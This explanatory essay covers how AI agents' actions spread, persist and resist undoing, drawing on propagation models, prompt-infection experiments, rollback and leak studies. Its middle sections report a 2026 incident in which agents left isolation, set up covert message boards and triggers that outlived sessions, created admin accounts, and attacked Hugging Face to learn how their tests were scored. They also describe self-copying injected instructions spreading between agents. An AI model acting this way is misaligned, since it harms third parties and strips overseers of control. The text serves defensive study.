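The company gave this agent access to three systems, but it can reach four. If an engineer cancels the key, the last arrow disappears and the agent can reach only three. A complete drawing would be much larger, because the staff chat leads to every employee who acts on what they read there, and the payment system leads to customers' bank accounts.

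Suppose the company leaves the key where it is and adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it never to touch the payment system. The agent will probably comply, but it can still reach that system. The key will still work if the model misreads a task, or if somebody hides an instruction in a bug report and the model follows it. Jarmak describes an agent that deleted a production database and then its backups. The operator thought of the two as separate, but a single credential worked on both.

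The same problem arises wherever a system checks an agent's permissions once and then leaves them in force. In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of permission to read email, which lets an agent summarize meeting notes but also collect password-reset links. They prove that no general method can determine in advance whether every possible agent will stay within a set of rules. Developers can still test a particular agent and may find it very reliable, but those tests only estimate how likely it is to misuse a route. An estimate of the worst case has to include every route the agent's permissions leave open, even those it is unlikely to misuse.

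These routes are hard to count because some lead outside the company. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts. One worry was that a company's agent might interact with a third party's agent that had access to a fourth or fifth party nobody had authorized. Interviewees wanted maps of an agent's direct, second-degree and third-degree connections. A company can map its own systems, but it has to rely on its suppliers for information about the rest.

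### Six routes

The simplest route is a permission that covers several systems, because a single misunderstanding can then do damage in all of them. Elsayed and Jones report that company agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One interviewee in healthcare pointed out that an employee with no right to see patient records could get them by using an agent that a colleague with access had made. Companies can reduce this risk by giving each agent its own permissions for each task and by checking the rights of the person asking.

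A stored credential, like the payment key in the repository, gives the agent access to a system that nobody meant it to reach. That system may contain more keys, so one forgotten file can open up many other systems. Engineers can block this route by keeping keys in a store that the agent cannot read. Keys that expire within minutes limit the damage, though anyone who sees a key can copy it.

An agent can also send one message to thousands of people. The message often asks them to do something, and those who act on it spread its effects to systems the agent can't access. If the subscription company's agent tells 4,000 customers to cancel a card that was never at risk, their banks will have to replace the cards. A limit on recipients, or a delay before sending, gives someone a chance to catch the mistake.

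Shared files and memory can pass a false claim to agents that read them later. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while four agents were organizing an event. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file whose name suggested an export of 93 contacts. The agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had made the file, and from what evidence, would have helped the agents recognize the mistake.

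Agents may be connected in ways their developers don't realize. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 14 public setups for testing agents. In one, they could pass data between two supposedly separate environments because the default settings put both on the same network. Disconnecting the receiving environment from the network closed the route. OpenAI has reported that its agents communicated through unauthorized channels in the tests that led to the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

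An agent's mistakes can spread through the code it writes. A faulty program runs with the permissions of everyone who installs it, so it can affect some of what each of them has access to. Agents now write much of the software that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A publisher's cryptographic signature proves where a program came from but not that it works, so testing each update before installing it gives better protection against mistakes.

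Many copies of one model can make the same mistake without passing anything to each other, much like the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco, so cutting the connections between agents does not help. Using different models helps somewhat, but Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents in AI Village also came from different companies. Staggering the work may help more, because the first few copies can reveal the mistake before the others start.

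### The arithmetic of propagation

Reach shows how far an effect could go. To estimate how far it will go, let *R* be the average number of further systems to which each affected system passes the effect. The first system affects *R* others, those affect *R*² between them, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first system, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The total is 2 systems at *R* = 0.5, 10 at *R* = 0.9 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. When *R* is close to 1, a small change in it therefore changes the total greatly.

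Epidemiologists use the same quantity for disease. *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number R_0 Across Compartmental Disease Models* (2026) defines it as the expected number of people one infected person will infect when everyone else is susceptible, and an epidemic can occur only if it is above 1. For agents too, the sum has no finite value once *R* is 1 or more, so only the size of the network or an intervention sets a limit. At *R* = 2, ten rounds of spread affect an average of 2,047 systems, and twenty rounds affect about two million.

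These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. If the number of systems that each system affects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, more than half of all chains at *R* = 0.9 end after one or two systems. The average is 10 because a few chains grow very long. An operator who has seen several errors end early therefore has little evidence about how far the next one will spread.

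For agents that are all alike, Wu and colleagues calculate *R* by multiplying fan-out by adoption. Fan-out is the number of other agents to which an affected agent passes something while it remains affected, and adoption is the fraction of those recipients that take it up. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses an adoption rate of 10.7%, the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most resistant model in the LivePI benchmark. With a fan-out of 10, *R* is 10 × 0.107 = 1.07, just over the threshold. With a fan-out of 20, *R* is 2.14, and one affected agent has an 85% chance of starting an outbreak that, in the mathematical model, never dies out. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the fan-out is the number of agents minus one, so a forum of 21 agents with this adoption rate has an *R* of 2.14.

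Two groups of agents can also keep an effect spreading between them when it would die out in either group alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) works through an example with invented numbers. Each affected agent in a well-connected group affects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated one. Each affected agent in the isolated group affects 0.45 others there and 0.55 in the connected group. Each group alone is below the threshold of 1, but because effects pass between them, the combined *R* is about 1.09. A company that tests each team of agents separately could miss this. In the same example, stricter isolation and faster removal of affected agents reduce the combined *R* to 0.38.

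The simple formula assumes that each system passes the effect on independently, that *R* stays constant, and that the effect never reaches the same system twice. Real networks break all three assumptions. Agents in one team keep contacting colleagues who are already affected, which reduces the total. Agents built on the same model tend to accept or reject the same error, which makes the total harder to predict. People also start correcting the error once they notice it, so *R* may fall over time.

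Harm that spreads like this is "unbounded" in the sense that the action itself does not limit it, although there are only so many computers, customers and dollars to affect. An engineer can calculate the most energy a car could bring to a crash before anyone drives it, but the most harm an email or a ten-line code change could do can't be calculated from its length, because that depends on who receives it and what they do next. If an agent can write only to one folder that nobody else reads, its surroundings tightly limit the harm it can do.

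### Experiments on spread between agents

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, ran an early experiment on instructions that agents pass to each other. They simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs. One agent started with a harmful instruction that included an order to pass it on. The instruction reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in the 10-agent town and 6.3 in the 20-agent town. The spread was almost exponential at first and slowed as fewer unaffected agents remained. The instruction soon died out unless it got the agents' memory system to rate it as important.

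Lee and Tiwari also tested teams that processed documents in sequence. The self-copying instruction succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the earlier messages than when they saw all. With partial histories, one agent failing to pass the instruction on was enough to stop it from spreading.

Ordinary errors can spread without an attacker. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent repeated the notice or relied on it, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In teams where one coordinator directs several workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while an error that began with a worker reached only 10% of the agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

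Those results probably overstate the danger of a casual mistake, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. In a separate test, they inserted false claims as ordinary messages. A plain claim usually corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs, but when they presented the claim as company policy, it did so in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

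An error can spread through an agent system before anyone notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five steps between the origin of the error and the first symptom. The error stayed in one part of the system in 10 runs, spread across two parts in 42, and spread across three or more in 43. Typically, an agent recorded something false about its task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In Magentic-One, one of the systems studied, 90% of the runs contained evidence against the error that no agent used. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch an error in time.

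Newer models resist some kinds of spread. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology to promote, such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over humans. They had refined the wording over many rounds to make it spread, but AI supremacy did not take hold among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, although it did on three other models. Harmless ideas spread more easily. Adoption was low when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which had to pass the idea to the rest. The paper concludes that the risk is "real but currently limited".

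A subtler influence may be harder to stop. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent toward a concept by giving it text with no apparent connection to that concept. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but persisted in both layouts they tried.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a short warning in an agent's prompt made it almost immune. This is consistent with Jarmak's point that a warning leaves an agent's reach unchanged, because the warning reduces adoption, and with it *R*, but removes no arrows from the graph. A warning is a simple and useful precaution against influences that its writer has foreseen. If an unforeseen influence gets past it, the agent can do as much damage as before.

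An agent's good behavior on its own may also be a poor guide to how it will behave after seeing a bad example. Wu and colleagues gave agents on four model setups 20 tasks in which a harmful shortcut was available. The agents took the shortcut in 0–5% of cases on normal versions of the tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they had to continue work in which another agent was about to take it. The second rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone simply asked them to do the harmful thing. The experiment covered a single handover of unsafe work that the researchers had produced on purpose, so it measures how often an agent adopts another's harmful behavior, not whether that behavior keeps spreading from agent to agent.

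To estimate from adoption rates whether an outbreak will occur, researchers need to know how many contacts each agent has, which some have had to assume. *AgentWorm* (2026) combined measured adoption rates of 40% to 84% with an assumed five contacts per agent, which gives an *R* of 2.0 to 4.2. It projected that if operators cleaned up 5% of affected agents in each cycle, about 95% of agents would be affected in the long run, even at the lower adoption rate. By the same formula, operators would have to clean up about two thirds of affected agents per cycle for the outbreak to die out. Fewer contacts would lower these projections.

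*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured *R* in a simulation instead. Each simulated person had an assistant with private memory. The assistants could not talk to each other, but they read and wrote files that their owners exchanged. For each of four models, the researchers ran three groups of 30 people and planted a self-copying instruction in three files in each group. The instruction reached 60–80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant model, and 90–100% of those running on the two least resistant. Early on, each affected assistant affected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. *R* then fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out, so the spread was limited by the size of the group.

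This was close to a worst case. The researchers had tuned the instruction separately for each model, which took more than 4,000 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The main version also needed the assistants to contact an outside server, so a company could stop it by blocking such contact.

The spread was also very uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the instruction to nobody, while the fifth that spread it most caused 69% of the transmissions. Screening the most widely read files could therefore prevent much of the spread with modest effort. In one run, a single file led to 22 of the 30 cases and was still affecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the instruction again from the next affected file it read.

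## Why can harm continue after an agent has stopped?

Stopping an agent ends its loop of tool calls, but whatever those calls started continues, because it runs on other machines or is under other people's control. The danger from a car usually ends when the car stops, while the harm from an agent may go on for months after it stops.

### What an agent leaves behind

Sometimes a command keeps running even after someone tries to interrupt it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests of harnesses, the ordinary programs that carry out a model's tool calls. The researchers pressed the stop key during a 30-second command in one mode of their own harness. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command "before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. An operator who trusted the report would have thought that nothing had changed.

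Other leftovers last much longer:

| What remains | Why it still has effects | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job | A server runs it at set times, with or without the agent | Find it and delete it |
| An access token | Other systems accept it until it expires | Revoke it |
| A queued message or payment | Another service delivers it later | Cancel it before delivery |
| Code merged into a shared program | Everyone who uses the program runs it | Install a corrected version |
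| A person or agent who believed the output | They act on it with their own permissions | Tell them before they act |

Like a scheduled job, the refund rule that the subscription company's agent added to the payment system keeps running after the agent stops. Suppose the rule wrongly refunds five $30 payments a day until someone finds and removes it after 90 days. The company loses 90 × $150 = $13,500. Shutting down the agent on the first day would not have reduced that loss, because only removing the rule stops the refunds.

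A token also remains usable after the agent that requested it has stopped, especially if the agent saved it in a file or gave it to a sub-agent. Revoking the token takes effect only when the systems that accept it receive the update. If a system updates its list of revoked tokens every ten minutes, a revoked token may work there for up to ten minutes more. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes that systems refuse a request when their revocation list is older than a fixed limit. This caps the delay, but a fault in distributing the list can then block legitimate work.

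Harm is hardest to stop when people or other agents have already accepted a false output as true. For example, an engineer who read the agent's wrong diagnosis may already have changed a server by hand. Nobody can warn all the readers without a record of who they were.

### When the alarm comes late

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm is still to come when someone detects an error. They built a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplied a schedule for the devices once at the start. An assistant read the schedule and handled users' requests, 30% of which involved switching a desk lamp. The third agent operated two other devices every five seconds and never read the schedule.

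The researchers planted a wrong entry in the schedule and triggered an alert 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, in the median run, the error had affected 15 of 81 tasks, and 7 faulty lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 followed, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert.

| Response to the late alert | Faulty lamp commands after the alert | Assistant | Commands from the unaffected agent |
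|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | Running | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | Running | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | Running | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | Stopped | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | Running | 0 |

Rejecting the schedule after the assistant had read it prevented nothing, because the error carried over from each request to the next through the assistant's memory. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule prevented every faulty command and kept all 45 answers correct.

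Emptying the queue of pending commands would not have helped much either. In seven other workflows, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the late alert came. Agents had issued only one of them by then, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not yet started.

Stopping the whole team protected the lamp but ended the assistant's service. That service was worth little in this setup, because none of the responses after the late alert restored correct answers. The loss was clearer in a second test, where language models prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar with one wrong booking. Stopping the assistant left all six user questions unanswered, while an assistant that had lost only its ability to act on the rooms answered five correctly.

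A desk lamp can do little harm. The exact counts depend on when the researchers chose to trigger the alert, and the first test used scripted programs instead of language models. But in the meeting-room test, the model that read the wrong booking accepted it in every run, including those with leading commercial models. Outside a laboratory, people may also take far longer than 15 seconds to notice a mistake.

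### The message board that came back

In 2026, OpenAI had a much larger problem with material its agents left behind. That spring, it was training and testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Starting in May, some of them left notes for each other in an internal service that stored software packages, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. OpenAI says in its technical report that an alert on June 27 led security staff to this activity, but the staff on call advised that the test run did not have to stop.

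On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. OpenAI paused some evaluations, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the erasure was a side effect. The people leading the response did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered.

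OpenAI restarted the experiments on July 7. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using messages and transcripts that OpenAI shared. Within about 20 hours, new agents were exchanging messages again. Later that evening, another agent started what became the main board, unaware that another already existed. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how OpenAI would score their tests.

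The wipe removed the messages but not the conditions that had produced them. The new agents shared a package service, as the old ones had, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The model behind most of the activity had also gone through part of its training while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a board. If so, the model had learned a habit that deleting files cannot remove.

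The agent that started the main board also gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents set up automatic triggers that sent information to the board after the agents had ended. Resetting an agent returned its memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, where other agents could still act on them.

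Stopping agents helped. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity on the board fell sharply. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But on July 19, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It reported that the whole model family had been shut down by July 23, then found one more version and shut that down on July 29.

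By then, the agents had affected several other organizations. They had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had stored files in an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name. They had also taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal, although Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

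Some of the access came from credentials that third parties had already exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 that belonged to Hugging Face users and posted them on the board for other agents to use. Shutting down the agents did not cancel these credentials, and OpenAI could not cancel them itself because they were another company's. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. The agents had also copied some private data to public pages, and shutting down the agents could not retrieve any copies people had already downloaded.

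OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and ran the tests with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would attack anyone. METR's investigators also had to rely on AI agents to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they expect that some errors remain. But the agents left behind ordinary things, such as notes, accounts, keys and files, that a well-behaved agent also leaves behind.

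### What would match a minimal risk condition?

For an agent, the simplest equivalent of a vehicle's stable stop would be an orderly pause. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, includes a test of what an agent does when someone interrupts it. The agent may hold or cancel queued work, save a checkpoint, report its status and ask for permission to resume. It fails if it keeps changing things, publishes its results or resumes without permission.

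An agent that passes is much safer to interrupt than one that only stops producing output, because it also deals with its own queued tasks. But it does nothing about faulty code that customers are already running.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) matches the minimal risk condition to a "verified fallback". Developers still have to decide what state the agent should fall back to.

Goujon's answer is to roll the system back to a stable state. Anything an agent does without human approval must be reversible within five minutes of the problem being detected. Before the agent acts, the system must have either a saved copy of the earlier state or a tested compensating action. Actions that cannot meet this requirement need human approval, however minor they are. The five-minute limit is a design target, and Goujon reports no measurements.

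### When rollback works and when it fails

Rollback works well when the agent has changed only something the company controls, someone notices quickly, and little else has happened in the meantime. If an agent gives a server too little memory and the website slows down, restoring the old setting solves the problem. Rollback also fixes a faulty page layout or an unwanted change to a file. In such cases it can do more than a vehicle's fallback, which parks the car but doesn't repair the broken sensor.

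The five-minute limit does not cover the time before anyone notices the damage. Suppose an agent corrupts some records in the subscription company's customer database at noon, and the company discovers this at 5 p.m. Restoring the noon copy takes only a few minutes, but if customers have placed 200 orders an hour since then, it also erases 1,000 genuine orders. The company could instead repair only the corrupted records, but it would first have to find them and everything that other programs had calculated from them.

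The earlier state may not be safe either. For example, if the agent's new checkout code is faulty, rolling it back restores the double charges. The stable state is then the less harmful of two bad options, just as stopping in a traffic lane may be the best a damaged car can do.

Running the work again after a rollback can repeat its effects on the outside world. Zhan and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, by returning the workflow to a checkpoint from before the error and letting it continue. This prevented further faulty actions in all 18 tests with bad data, but the system re-ran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. Some repeated actions are harmless, such as switching on a lamp that is already on, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice. Many payment services ignore a repeated request if it carries the same identifying number as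 the original. That protection fails if the rollback erases the number, because the agent will create a new one.

Goujon's rule avoids some of these failures by sending irreversible actions to a human. The subscription company's agent would need approval for its refunds and apologies, since neither a bank transfer nor an email can be reliably reversed within five minutes. But somebody still has to classify each action in advance, which can be difficult. Installing new checkout code looks reversible because the old version is still there, but restoring it doesn't undo the payments customers have made since the new version went live.

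Rollback also fails if the cause of the problem remains. In July 2026, OpenAI installed a fresh package service, which was in effect a return to a clean state, but new agents were leaving messages in it within days.

### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a job can also leave data inconsistent. Suppose the subscription company wants to store its 100,000 prices in cents instead of dollars, and asks an agent to multiply each one by 100. Someone stops the agent after 60,000. A $20 subscription is now stored as 2,000 if the agent reached it and as 20 if it did not. A checkout page that still reads the numbers as dollars will show some customers a price of $2,000, while one that has switched to cents will charge others 20 cents. Restarting the job from the beginning would multiply the first 60,000 prices a second time.

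Databases can solve this problem in simple cases by letting a program group its changes into a *transaction*, which the database either completes or cancels in full. If all the prices are in one database, an agent that stops halfway through the transaction leaves them as they were. But a single transaction rarely covers a job that spans several companies' systems, such as moving customer accounts from one supplier to another.

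*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that killing an agent's command together with everything it started gives a clean stop but loses partial work. The alternative is to let the command finish in the background and tell the model that it is still running. In the researchers' harness, killing a run at one moment during startup left both its command and its lock behind. A lock is a marker that normally prevents two programs from using the same resource at once, so an abandoned one can block other work until somebody clears it.

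Handing the unfinished job back to an agent does not reliably fix the problem. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing a request while the agents were partway through a task on a website. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile the changes they had already made with the new request. Further messages from the user generally helped, but unevenly.

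A Level 4 car with a failed sensor may keep driving until it reaches the shoulder, because stopping immediately can be more dangerous. The same is sometimes true of an agent. If the price conversion is correct and the operator wants to stop the agent only to free up a server, it is safer to let it finish the last 40,000 prices, but if the conversion is wrong, every further price adds to the damage. The person who presses the stop button may not yet know whether the conversion is correct.

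Developers can make that choice less damaging by planning stopping points before the work begins. If the agent converts the prices in batches of 1,000 and records each batch's completion in the same transaction as the price changes, whoever takes over knows exactly which prices have changed. The checkout page can use the same records to read every price correctly in the meantime.

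## Which effects of an agent's actions cannot be taken back?

Suppose the subscription company's agent deletes the customer list by mistake while tidying a shared folder. The company can restore the list from last night's backup and lose at most a day's changes. If the agent instead emails the list to a stranger, restoring a backup won't remove the stranger's copy.

Deletion is permanent when no copy is left, as when an agent deletes a database together with its backups. A leak is also permanent because the owner cannot reach the leaked copy to erase it. More backups protect against deletion, but each backup is another copy that somebody could steal or forget to erase.

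### Three conditions for an exact undo

*Restoration* returns the affected state exactly to what it was before the action. *Compensation* is a later action that offsets an effect without undoing it, such as a refund or a correction. *Disclosure* gives information to someone who did not have it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The complete earlier state exists in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
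- Whoever wants to undo the action can write that state back with the permissions they already have, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A private file with a saved copy can meet all three conditions. An audit log may record the old price of every subscription, but it does not give anyone permission to change the prices back. The condition about outsiders can fail within seconds. If the agent puts a wrong price on the public website, a customer may buy at that price before the company corrects the page.

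Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes and apply them to 536 tools that agents can use, drawn from 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What it means | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The tool only reads | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | 18 | 3.4% |
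| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or offset | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of these tools change nothing. Of the 203 that make changes, 115 have effects in the least recoverable class and only 31 have restorable effects. These are counts of available tools, not of how often agents use them.

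The ratings are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher, meaning less recoverable, and 6 were lower. Agreement was good at the irreversible end, where 30 of 34 ratings matched, but Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools in the restorable class to less recoverable classes. If the same pattern held across all 536 tools, about 31% would be irreversible instead of 21.5%.

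A review by a co-author with AI suggestions cannot settle which ratings are right. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which depends as much on the company using the tool as on the tool itself. Still, the claim "we can put it back exactly as it was" held up least well.

### When an undo destroys someone else's work

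Restoring an old state can erase later work, like the 1,000 genuine orders in the earlier database example. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague changed the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the choice to a person.

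In a database test, the agent created a table, and somebody later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the new row. A program that checked the undo by comparing the database's states before the agent acted and after the undo would have reported complete success.

The same action can also be reversible in one place and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored plain text but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a formatted editor. These were small tests on purpose-built files and pages, so they cannot show how often an undo fails in ordinary use, but they do show that a tool's name is not enough to tell whether its effects are reversible.

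### Leaked data

Suppose the agent publishes the customer list on a public web page, and an employee takes the page down an hour later. By then, copies may exist in several places:

- **Caches.** Many websites use a network of servers that keep temporary copies of pages close to their readers. The company can clear the copies held by a network it pays for, and others expire by themselves. Search engines may go on showing an extract until they visit the page again or grant a removal request.
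- **Archives.** A public web archive may have saved the page. Its operators can hide or delete the copy, but they decide whether to do so.
- **Private downloads.** The server's log may show which network addresses fetched the page. It cannot show who was using them or what they did with the file.

Files in code repositories are especially hard to take back because repositories are designed to preserve old versions. Deleting a file from the current version leaves it in the history, and everyone who has copied the repository normally has that history too. The company can remove the file from its own repository's history, but not from other people's copies.

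Anyone with a copy can also pass it on. The arithmetic of propagation described earlier applies here, except that deleting one holder's copy doesn't remove the copies that person has already sent. If the list went to one stranger the company can identify, a polite request to delete it may well work and is worth making immediately, but the company can't check that the list was deleted.

An agent may also have made its own copies. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on agents that keep information from one task to the next. They warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. For example, if the agent summarized a customer's complaint in its notes, deleting the complaint leaves the summary. The 435 works they examined focused more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it or discarding it.

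An agent can leak data through a tool that only reads web pages. Fetching a page sends its address to the site's server, and that address can contain data that the site's owner then learns, such as a customer's email address added to the end.

Waghmare and Sufi tested two safeguards by replaying recorded runs of agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The first safeguard, which required approval for every change, would have stopped the agent before 18 of those actions. The second treats any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have stopped the agent before all 29, catching the additional 11 because it treats reading the web as a possible leak.

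Deletion rights offer limited help. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can require an organization to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, and the organization normally has a month to respond. This works against a company that can be found and obeys the law. But the right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal duties and legal claims, and the regulation does not cover purely personal or household activity. An organization that has published data it must erase also has to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about the request, but it does not have to make them comply.

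The right to deletion also has geographic limits. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a search engine required to remove links under EU law does not have to remove them worldwide. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it does not apply to a leaked price list or product design. Thieves will ignore deletion requests, but the right can still benefit people whose details are on a leaked list by keeping that list out of ordinary commerce.

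Encryption is the main technical exception. If the file was already encrypted when the stranger received it, and the stranger never had the key, the company can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key.

### Exposed credentials

The owner of a leaked password or key can make it useless, which isn't possible with a leaked customer list. Once a company revokes a key, the systems that check it reject every copy, including copies the company doesn't know about.

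Revoking a key prevents only its future use. Suppose the agent saves the key to the customer database in a public repository at noon, and the company revokes it at 12:30. If a thief downloaded 4,000 customer records at 12:15, revocation protects only the records that customers add later. The thief may also have used the key to create a new account, which will keep working until somebody finds it. During the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, replacing the exposed credentials did not remove private data that agents had already copied to public pages.

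Half an hour is long enough for outsiders to find an exposed key. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment with 75 private repositories, each containing a working key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Codatus made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours, and outsiders began reading them after about six minutes.

Not everyone who tries an exposed key is a criminal. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, posted AWS keys on GitHub as bait. Alerts arrived within minutes, and almost all the attempts to use the keys appeared to come from one company. In another test, somebody may have collected the keys early and tried them only days later, so a key that nobody tries on the first day may still have been copied.

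Rudgers (2026), in *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover*, describes attackers who found keys in a publicly accessible storage folder and gained full administrative control of the account in under ten minutes.

Owners are much slower to replace leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the leaked credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked a year later. Of the credentials detected in 2025, 77% were still valid, according to a GitGuardian chart. The company attributes the delay to fear of outages, since replacing a key may break every program that still relies on the old one.

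GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in alarming figures, and it acknowledges that many of the credentials that still work could do little damage. Still, strangers can find a leaked key within minutes, and it may keep working for years if its owner doesn't revoke it. Revoking a key is often free, but most owners in GitGuardian's sample had not done so.

Coding agents may be making credential leaks more common. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that about 28.65 million credentials leaked through public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Commits with an AI assistant as co-author were twice as likely to contain a leaked credential. This does not prove that the assistants caused the difference, because people who use them may also work faster or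 have less experience.

### Sent messages

When a company sends an email, its mail server passes the message to the recipient's server. Once that server accepts the message, the sender no longer controls it, and standard email has no command for taking it back.

Features labeled "undo" or "recall" work around this by delaying a message or deleting delivered copies. Gmail's Undo Send waits up to 30 seconds before sending, so a user who cancels in time prevents the disclosure. Outlook's recall can delete a message from other mailboxes in the sender's organization, because the organization controls them, but not from an outside customer's mailbox. WhatsApp can delete a message for everyone in a chat because both sides use its app, but recipients may already have read it or taken a screenshot, and they see a notice that the sender deleted something.

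A short sending delay is therefore the only one of these features that reliably lets a sender take a message back, but it helps little when nobody is watching. People often notice a mistake just after sending an email, but an agent that has not detected an error has no reason to cancel the message. It may have sent thousands more by the time an employee reads one.

Once customers have read an agent's message, the company can only compensate for its effects. Suppose the agent wrongly tells 4,000 customers that their subscriptions end on Friday. If 3,000 of them read the message and 60% of those also read the correction, 1,200 people still believe the false one. Some customers who read the correction will already have signed up with a competitor. Others may take it for a scam because it is an unexpected email asking them to ignore an earlier one.

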